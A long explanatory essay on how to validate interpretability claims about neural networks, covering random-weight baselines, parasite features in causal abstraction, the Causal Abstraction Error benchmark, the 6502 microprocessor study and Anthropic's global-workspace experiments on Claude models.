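In a well-known cautionary example from neuroscience, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

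Researchers often score descriptions of autoencoder latents automatically. One language model describes a latent after seeing texts that activate it, and the score measures how well that description predicts which other texts activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. A random transformer's activations still contain information about the text, so a latent can track a real property, such as the presence of a certain word, even though the network has learned nothing about it. A high score is therefore evidence that the latent tracks a property of the text, but not that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

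Another control is to scramble the data. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and checking whether a probe could learn those labels too. If it can, its success on real labels may be due to memorisation. Arora and colleagues later used a control of this kind for causal abstraction. Rajpal and Goodman scrambled training targets for a different purpose, since doing so changed what the network itself learned.

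*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. In a simple version, researchers would repeat their whole search, including training the map, on 19 untrained networks. If the search fit trained and untrained networks equally well, the trained network would have the best fit of the 20 only 5% of the time.

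An untrained network is a weak baseline, though. Scoring better than it shows that training made a difference, but a wrong algorithm that shares a variable with the right one could also score better. In Li and colleagues' experiment on a logical formula, for instance, a site that held only one input seemed to hold the final answer. The comparison should therefore include the most plausible alternative algorithms too.

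### What recurs from one run to the next

A result is less likely to be an accident if it reappears when researchers fit a new autoencoder to the same network or train a new network. If it doesn't reappear, that means something different in each case.

If two autoencoders describe the same network differently, the difference comes from the method. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* cites another 2025 paper whose title reports such differences, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Descriptions can also differ because of the number of latents. A larger autoencoder might have separate latents for French news and French poetry where a smaller one has a single latent for French. This is harmless if the narrow latents can be grouped back into the broad one. Two lists of latents that are the same size but can't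 be matched at all are more worrying, although each could be an incomplete sample of real features.

Two separately trained networks may work differently, or they may keep the same variable in different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron is too strict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares circuits through the more abstract representations they share. But it notes that a given network may map onto a given high-level model in several ways, so the comparison doesn't remove the original problem.

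Recurrence also doesn't support a description if the method produces the same result whatever the network does. Sutter and colleagues repeated their test on five versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, each trained from a different random start. One version never learned the task, and on another the non-linear map failed, perhaps because the map was badly trained. They found perfect alignments in most of the remaining tests, including some on untrained models. These experiments don't establish how often circuits recur in large language models.

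### Restricting the map

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found evidence for this restriction in networks they trained to use a known algorithm. The networks had to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for whether a pair of items matches. A network can compute "p and q" and "q and r" first, or it can compute "p or r" first and use the equivalent formula "q and (p or r)". When they trained a network to use the first method, a linear map gave that method a perfect score and the second about 75 per cent. When they trained a network to use the second method, that method got a perfect score and the first got about 65 per cent. Non-linear maps removed almost all of the difference between the scores.

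In this case the linear restriction led to the right algorithm, but it would miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Arbitrary linear maps may also be too permissive. Neuroscientists often use linear regression to match brain recordings to a computer model, and Geiger and colleagues report that some of them have this concern.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can mislead. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A direction elsewhere in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can link the neuron to that direction and make the model appear to follow the absurd rule that men take "is" and women take "are".

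For example, suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The base sentence about a man has the values (−3, −1), and the source sentence about a woman has (3, −1). Swapping along the diagonal between the two directions adds 3 to both values, so the base becomes (0, 2). The number is now plural and the model writes "are", as the false rule predicts, even though changing the gender neuron alone would not change the verb.

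Sutter and colleagues call this kind of direction a parasite feature. It distinguishes inputs, but its apparent effect comes from an unrelated direction that controls the output. Real models can have directions that separate inputs without driving the behaviour in question, even though they don't have neurons built to be inert. Distributed alignment search found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The example also suggests checking for parasite features by changing each of the two directions separately.

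Another possible restriction is to give each high-level variable its own group of low-level ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under intervention doesn't establish where a variable is located, but separate groups do. However, the construction in the theorem already gives every variable its own coordinate, so separate groups add no protection if the map that creates the coordinates is unrestricted. Requiring separate groups of actual neurons is a real restriction, but it would miss a variable like a + b in the adding network, which is spread over two neurons that both also depend on c. It also didn't prevent the 159 matches in the XOR network, all of which used actual neurons.

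### Testing on new inputs

A map that works like a list of input pairs should fail on inputs that aren't on the list. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. In their main experiment on Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps gave no alignment for the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

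This is the best evidence that new inputs can expose a false alignment. It also shows that it matters what is new about them, because new sentences with familiar names hadn't been enough. Researchers who don't know what a map has memorised may not know which part of the input to change.

Some false descriptions should still pass when tested on new inputs. If a direction distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects in general, a parasite feature that uses it will also work for nouns that were not used to fit the map. The XOR network has only four inputs, apart from noise, so there are no new ones to test. The two readings of its output neuron differ only under intervention.

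### Preferring the simpler account

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations by their virtues, the qualities that make one theory better than another when both fit the data. Simplicity is the best-known virtue, and it works well for rejecting false models that rely on an unlimited map. If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, the adding network has 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. A lookup map for the false model needs an entry for nearly every pair, while the true model needs only the direction (0.8, −0.6). If the map counts as part of the explanation, the true model is far simpler.

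Researchers have tried similar ideas for probes, such as measuring how much accuracy improves with each increase in complexity, or minimizing the combined length of the descriptions of the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate over how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity was never resolved. The result depends on how researchers measure complexity and how much accuracy they will give up for a simpler probe.

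Simplicity is a poor guide for choosing among short accounts. "Not P" is simpler than "Q and not P", but whether the XOR network ignores Q depends on its weights. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different account. Training also doesn't always find the method that people would consider simplest. For example, the network trained on clock arithmetic used Fourier transforms. Preferring explanations that make risky predictions is more useful here, because it leads researchers to turn off P and Q together and look at the output.

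### When several descriptions can all be true

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict and control a network, any account that does both may be good enough. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different quantities but make the same predictions. Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap in distributed alignment search can work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied, along similar lines, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model.

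Accepting several descriptions is harmless when any two of them agree about every intervention that both cover. The months and sums in Llama are one example, and the two formulas that differ only by swapping 1 and 0 are another. Such descriptions can differ in detail or vocabulary, and researchers can choose whichever suits their purpose.

When two descriptions predict different results for the same intervention, the difference matters even if nobody has tried it yet. If an engineer plans to hold P off in the XOR network while both inputs are on, one reading predicts that the output will change to 1 and the other predicts that it will stay at 0, so at least one of them would mislead the engineer. A parasite feature has a similar flaw. It correctly predicts what happens when someone moves the activations along the combined direction, but a developer who tried to correct the model's verbs by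 erasing its information about gender would find that nothing had changed.

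## Tests on systems whose levels are known

Researchers can check a test of higher-level descriptions by applying it to a system they already understand. If the test accepts a false description of a simple adding circuit or rejects a true one, nobody should rely on it for a language model.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up one of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall).

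Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, and gates form circuits that add binary numbers. The chip keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether they could reach this description with their methods.

They first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for just one. Some of the 186 were necessary only for Donkey Kong, but they do simple jobs such as adding bits, which the other games happened not to need while starting up. It would therefore be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors",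 as a neuroscientist might.

The recordings were just as misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves the prediction of another's. This correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six variables, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on both signals, but knowing about them doesn't explain how it carries out an instruction.

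Neuroscientists disagreed about what the study meant for their field. Anthony Zador said in the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that it put into words what many thoughtful people already believed, while Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading". In Communications of the ACM, Michael Lewicki objected that one group's failure doesn't show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools.

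For interpretability, the damage experiment is the most instructive part. Jonas and Kording could intervene on any transistor, but they had no hypothesis about which variables the transistors encode, and starting up a game uses too many functions at once to isolate one. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and that the damage would have been far more informative if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running. Someone who suspects that eight particular transistors hold the number in the accumulator can change that number, run an addition and check whether the sum changes as predicted.

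### Ten systems and thirty metrics

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of check into a benchmark in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. For each of ten systems, they wrote a low-level simulation, a high-level model that specialists accept, and the abstraction map between the two. They then deliberately broke each pair, usually in several ways.

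| System | Low level | High level | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Gas law | Density too high for the law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for population sizes | Animals die of old age |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Heat doesn't spread in the equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too fast in the equation |
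| Magnet | Atoms with positions and spins | Spins on a rigid grid | Coupling between spins doubled |
| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a target in its neighbours | Map points to cells that aren't neighbours |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Addition of two-bit numbers | "Or" in place of XOR |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates that add two bits | "Or" in place of XOR |
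| Compiled transformer | Transformer states | Program that ranks tokens | Ranks reversed |
| 6502 processor | Transistors | Logic gates, and instructions | One bit of the accumulator stuck at 0 |

The 6502 appears in three pairings: transistors with gates, gates with instructions, and transistors with instructions. All three are valid, so gates and instructions are both correct higher levels for the chip, with instructions the coarser of the two. In the broken version, the highest bit of the eight-bit accumulator is always 0. An instruction that should leave 200 in the accumulator leaves 72 instead, but results below 128 are still correct.

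The transformer comes from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The program gives each token its rank by size, so the input (2, 5, 3) produces (0, 2, 1). Because the weights are compiled from this program, we know in advance what the transformer computes.

Méloux and colleagues scored the valid and broken pairs with more than thirty metrics. Observational metrics compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs. Functional metrics compare how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each input. Information-theoretic and representational metrics measure what information the system's states contain, for example by testing whether a probe can read a high-level variable from them. Causal metrics compare the results of interventions.

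After rescaling, most scores run from 0 for no error to 1 for the largest error. A metric passes if it gives at most 0.10 to a valid description and at least 0.15 to an invalid one, so a metric that gives 0.12 fails in either case. Méloux and colleagues chose these thresholds after seeing the scores. The thresholds are reasonable for comparing metrics on these ten systems, but nobody has shown that 0.10 is the right limit for a system outside the benchmark.

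### The Causal Abstraction Error

The metric that did best is one that Méloux and colleagues introduced, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It measures how far a description departs from the consistency condition for causal abstraction, averaged over many interventions:

CAE = average of D(H under ν, τ(L under μ))

Here ν is an intervention on the high-level model H, μ is a matching intervention on the low-level system L, τ is the abstraction map, and D measures the difference between the two results. If the system is itself random, the average is also over that randomness.

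Researchers can choose the interventions in two ways. In the top-down version, they pick one or more high-level variables at random, give them random values, and then pick a low-level state that the map translates into those values. In the bottom-up version, they set low-level variables at random and use the map to work out the matching high-level intervention. A perfect description scores zero in both versions, but an imperfect one can get a different score in each.

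The CAE also tests the unmapped variables, which the description treats as irrelevant. In a chosen share of trials, researchers set the mapped variables as usual and then randomize every unmapped variable. They add Gaussian noise to continuous variables, shift whole numbers by −1, 0 or 1, and redraw true-or-false variables at random. They make no corresponding change to the high-level model, because it has no such variables. If the unmapped variables don't matter, the result should stay the same, so any change counts as an error.

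An earlier measure, from *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023), takes the worst error over all interventions. The average used in CAE is easier to estimate from a sample and also gives a sense of how wrong a description is. For example, the ideal gas law had a CAE of 0.02 when predicting the pressure of a thin gas from its volume and temperature. The error rose steadily as Méloux and colleagues packed the particles more tightly, and was close to 1 at the highest densities. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the particles and their attraction to one another, stayed below 0.05 up to higher densities before it failed too. Changing the ideal gas law so that pressure grew with the square root of temperature raised the error to about 0.7 even in a thin gas.

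### An omitted variable that secretly matters

Méloux and colleagues also built six small systems with false descriptions that are hard to catch. One has an input x, an intermediate variable m and an output y, and the high-level model claims that y simply copies m. The system also has two unmapped variables, a and b, both normally 0. In the valid case they have no effect. In the invalid case the output is

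y = m or (a XOR b)

so y is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of a and b is 1.

| m | a | b | Output of the system | Output the description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary use a and b stay at 0, so the description is always right. Intervening on m doesn't reveal the mistake either, because y copies m whenever a and b are equal. Replacing a and b with zeros, a common way to test a circuit, changes nothing because they are already 0. The description is wrong only when m is 0 and a and b differ.

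If a test sets m at random and redraws a and b independently, with both values equally likely, this happens in a quarter of trials. Each wrong output counts as an error of 1, so the average error is 0.25, above the threshold of 0.15. But if the test redraws a and b in only half of its trials, the average falls to 0.125, which is below the threshold but still higher than a valid description should produce. The result therefore depends partly on how often researchers redraw the unmapped variables.

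### What the other metrics missed

The table below lists the six false descriptions and the results of the causal metrics. The fourth column gives interchange intervention accuracy, and the fifth gives the results for a version of the CAE that leaves unmapped variables alone.

| What is wrong | True system | False description | Interchange accuracy | CAE without disturbance | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
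| Hidden influence | An unmapped resource changes the number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Hidden backup path | y = m or (a XOR b) | y = m | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Step that does nothing | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
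| Wrong rule for unused states | y is on if m is at least 2, but m is only ever 0 or 2 | y is on if m is at least 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Missing step | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Interchange intervention accuracy does not detect the wrong intermediate value because it compares only outputs. Suppose x is 1 on the base input and 5 on the source input. The swap sets m to 10 in the system, which outputs 13, and to 15 in the false description, which also outputs 13 because ⅔ × 15 + 3 = 13. The two errors in the description cancel in every swap. The CAE detects the mistake because it can set m to the same number in both models or compare the values of m directly.

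The results in the last two rows are the opposite of what I would expect. An ordinary swap of m should expose the missing step, because it changes y in the system but not in the description. The swap should not reveal the wrong rule for unused states, because the source runs never produce m = 1. The reported results probably depend on how Méloux and colleagues implemented the swaps, or on the noise in their systems, and I would not treat them as general facts about interchange interventions.

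None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic metrics caught all six. For the step that does nothing, the system and the description both give y = 3x + 2 for every input, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart. A probe can read m from the system whether or not y depends on it. On the ten main systems, some metrics failed for other reasons. Those that compare whole trajectories apply only to systems that change over time. Several functional and information-theoretic metrics gave high errors even to valid descriptions, because they respond to details of how values are distributed that don't affect whether interventions match. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they often computed one functional metric, Sobol indices, from too few samples to judge it fairly. The benchmark did not test effective information or Ψ.

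The CAE's perfect record counts for less because the same researchers designed both the metric and the failures. The evidence for disturbing unmapped variables is especially weak. Most of the ten main systems have no unmapped variables, so on those the full CAE and the version without disturbance are the same test. Méloux and colleagues name the gene network and the logic circuit as exceptions, but their detailed description of the logic circuit includes no unmapped variables either. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the hidden influence and the hidden backup path, which they designed to require the disturbance.

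### The cost of catching a rare error

On most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell the broken description from the valid one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisier. These figures come from comparing the two descriptions' scores, but researchers who study a new system have no valid description to compare with and have to judge a score on its own.

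To see how the number of interventions needed grows with sequence length, Méloux and colleagues compiled the ranking program for sequences of 2 to 15 tokens. They paired each transformer with a description that wrongly gives the first token the highest rank instead of the lowest when that token is the smallest. In a sequence of ℓ different tokens, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. They calculated that catching the mistake 95 per cent of the time should take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and their measurements closely matched this prediction. The number of interventions depended on how rare the mistake was, not on the transformer's internal complexity.

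If an error appears on a fraction p of interventions, the probability that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing this probability to 5 per cent takes about 3/p trials when p is small, and somewhat fewer when p is larger, as it is for short sequences.

The trapdoor in the complaint network affects one microstate in 1,024, so p is about 0.001 if researchers set the ten detectors at random. Thirty interventions would have a 3 per cent chance of catching it, and 300 would have a 26 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000. The top-down method would need more, because it first picks N, the number of active detectors, from 11 possible values, and then picks one of the microstates with that N. The trapdoor is one of 210 microstates with N = 4, so each trial has a 1 in 2,310 (11 × 210) chance of hitting it, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 6,900 trials.

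The description would still pass if one trial in 1,000 triggered the trapdoor, because an error of 1 on that trial gives an average error of 0.001, and the limit for a valid description is 0.10. Researchers who care about rare failures therefore need to report the largest error as well as the average.

Testers also need to search for failures instead of sampling at random. A jailbreak that works on one prompt in a billion would take about 3 billion random trials to find. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future work could use earlier results to choose each intervention, which might find some rare errors much sooner.

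### When the disturbance is the problem

Overwriting unmapped variables can also make a good description look bad, by putting the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits in pretrained language models and in networks with known mechanisms. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the better score on the usual faithfulness measure agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

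The result depended heavily on what replaced the signals outside the circuit. One task was to complete a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacements were signals from another prompt, and in 53.4 per cent, slightly worse than chance, when they were zeros. For circuits found by four automatic methods, with signals from other prompts as replacements, the score gave the wrong ranking in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

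Geng and colleagues attribute these mistakes partly to the changed conditions in which the circuit operates. In 100 cases they selected because the mistake persisted, restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong choice in 96. They judged which circuit was better by its agreement with the model's answers, but they also replaced outside signals when measuring that agreement, so their standard isn't independent of the problem.

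Setting unmapped variables to zero would miss the hidden XOR path, while strong random noise could change a language model's output even if the variables it affects normally make no difference. Using activations from many other prompts is a sensible compromise, but it can miss a combination that no ordinary prompt produces.

### From small systems to language models

For the systems that most resemble a language model, the benchmark compares only inputs and results. The compiled transformer's abstraction map covers the input tokens and the output ranks but none of the activations in between. For the 6502, the benchmark compares the three levels only by the values in the registers. These comparisons show that the models agree about inputs and results, but not that the CAE can identify the right variable inside a network.

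Compiled transformers also have weights unlike those that training produces. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, partly addresses this. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), InterpBench's makers retrain Tracr models to keep the compiled circuit but have weights and activations closer to those of ordinary transformers. Such networks would be a better test of the CAE, although someone still chose their circuits in advance.

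Méloux and colleagues built every abstraction map by hand, using what they already knew about the system. On the 6502, for example, they had to ignore two bits of the register that holds the chip's status flags, because those bits don't store lasting information. Otherwise, every instruction that affects the flags would have seemed to break a valid description. They could make this adjustment because the chip is documented. A language model has no such documentation, so a high error could mean that the proposed level is false or only that the map contains a similar mistake.

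Researchers must also decide which activations to treat as unmapped. Some low-level variables carry a high-level variable's effect from one place to another, so disturbing them should change the result. In the logic circuit, Méloux and colleagues label such wires "internal" and leave them out of the test. It is much less clear which activations in a language model are internal, and a researcher could protect a false description by applying that label to every activation found to affect the result.

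All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, so they predict a single result for each intervention. A description of a chatbot is more likely to give probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance that it refuses a certain kind of request. The CAE can compare probabilities, and its software supports this, but Méloux and colleagues didn't test it with a high-level model that has randomness of its own. Estimating each probability would take repeated runs, in addition to the interventions needed to find rare errors.

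Finally, the CAE evaluates a map already chosen, so it doesn't exclude contrived maps like those that can align almost any algorithm with a network. Méloux and colleagues require separate groups of low-level variables, but this rules out only some of these maps. A low CAE therefore needs the same checks against contrived maps as a high interchange intervention accuracy does.

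## The global workspace as a candidate level

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude language models contain something like the "workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. In their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they tested the idea with a long series of interventions, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

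Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, tries to explain why people can describe and reason about only some of what their brains process. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace has limited capacity, so contents compete to enter. In a later neural version by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, entry is sudden and all-or-nothing, which they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate dispute over whether a system with a workspace also has feelings.

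### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for whatever a model is ready to say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary:

1. Take the residual stream h(t) at position t in some layer, and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the final layer at that position and every later position t′. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the effect.
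2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

3. Multiply J by the unembedding matrix. Each row of the product is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later.

The averaging helps separate a concept from the model's use of it in a particular text. In a question about legs, for example, a push towards "spider" may also raise the probability of "eight", but such effects should mostly cancel out over a thousand unrelated texts. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's usual final steps and look at the highest-ranked tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer represents tokens in the same way as the final layer.

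There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of all sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. In a plane with three J-lens vectors and a limit of one at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. The point in the J-space closest to an activation is its J-space component, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

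Swapping the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation tests what a concept does. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and doesn't change the part of the activation orthogonal to both vectors. Unlike an interchange intervention, the swap needs no second input. The vectors also weren't trained to make the swaps succeed, so contrived maps are less of a worry than in distributed alignment search.

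### Reporting and controlling the contents

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties that the theory associates with a workspace. The workspace's contents should be reportable, change in response to instructions, carry the steps of internal reasoning, serve many different tasks, and play no part in routine processing.

To test report, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from one of 14 categories and then name it. When the category was sports, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". This is less surprising than it looks, because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on what the model says.

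In a second, more informative version of the experiment, they made a vector for each concept from the model's activations when someone asks about it, then split the vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent of trials, and swapping the J-lens vectors themselves did so in 88 per cent.

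They had rescaled both parts to the same size, which favours the J-space component by making it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it was in the original vector. But the rescaling doesn't explain the whole difference. In a related experiment, they added a concept to the activations while the model read a question about whether it could detect an inserted thought, and the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

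In a test of control, the models were told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" in the middle of the copied sentence. When the models were told to work out 3² − 2, it showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without any such instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

However, just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling a model not to think about the concept hardly reduced its presence, though describing it as irrelevant did reduce it. When Opus 4.5, a larger model, had to keep a silent count of the characters in a line, between 14 and 56 per cent of the top-ranked numbers were right, depending on how the instruction was phrased. Better evidence of control comes from giving a model the same passage with different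 tasks. In one passage where the next word was an adjective, a word for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions when Sonnet 4.5 had to name the part of speech, but at none when it had to predict the word itself.

### Reasoning with the contents

Completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider, a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

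The vector for "spider" might contain part of the vector for "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that later layers computed the answer from the concept. Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's representation of each intermediate concept as before, this time on 90 prompts.

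| | Concept the model names | Unspoken step in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space component | 6–7% | about 10–15% |
| Success when swapping J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first column, success means the new concept is among the top five answers; in the second, it means the answer implied by that concept ranks first. In the last row, researchers changed the remainder but kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so that part of the effect must have passed through the J-space.

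A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, for the language to Chinese, for the continent to Asia and for the currency to the yuan. That example worked unusually well. In the systematic test, which covered sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Number swaps succeeded least often. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or its representations of them may not match the J-lens vectors for number words.

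### What survives without the J-space

The fifth property is that routine processing should bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each with several tasks. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named. When the task was to name a famous author in that language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

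The same split appeared with line length. Models that continue text with fixed line breaks have to track each line's length, but number words were almost absent from the J-space during this task. When the models were asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement never moved the line breaks.

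To remove the J-space more generally, they deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was already likely to say next. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version of this deletion. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Scores hardly changed for multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Sonnet 4.5 kept more of its ability to solve maths problems if it could write out the steps.

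These results suggest that some tasks need the J-space and others don't, but the split doesn't clearly match the one between deliberate and automatic tasks. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, yet the deletion also lowered Haiku 4.5's scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while most of the damaged ones required it to find its own words. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the deletion left most next-word predictions on ordinary text intact. Gurnee and colleagues have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for language models, as not needing the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so no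 experiment could count against it.

### How much it holds and where it goes

The J-space has recognisable contents between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. At a typical position there, about 25 J-lens vectors are active. They explain at most 10 per cent more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions.

The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once, and one or two in any single layer. When the list contained only animals, the J-space soon held nearly all 80 animals, including those the model had not yet reached. The vectors seem to have represented the category jointly.

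Other measurements concern broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it does not amplify the output directions of single neurons in this way. Gurnee and colleagues also picked out the 1 per cent of attention heads that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. Switching these heads off reduced correct reports of inserted thoughts from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers caused no drop. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

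### What the commentators accepted

Anthropic published three invited commentaries as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the experiments, call the result a landmark but list several differences from the brain. One is that the brain's workspace has loops that sustain activity over time, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Another is that 25 concepts would far exceed the three or four items that human working memory is usually thought to hold, although the list experiment reduces that gap.

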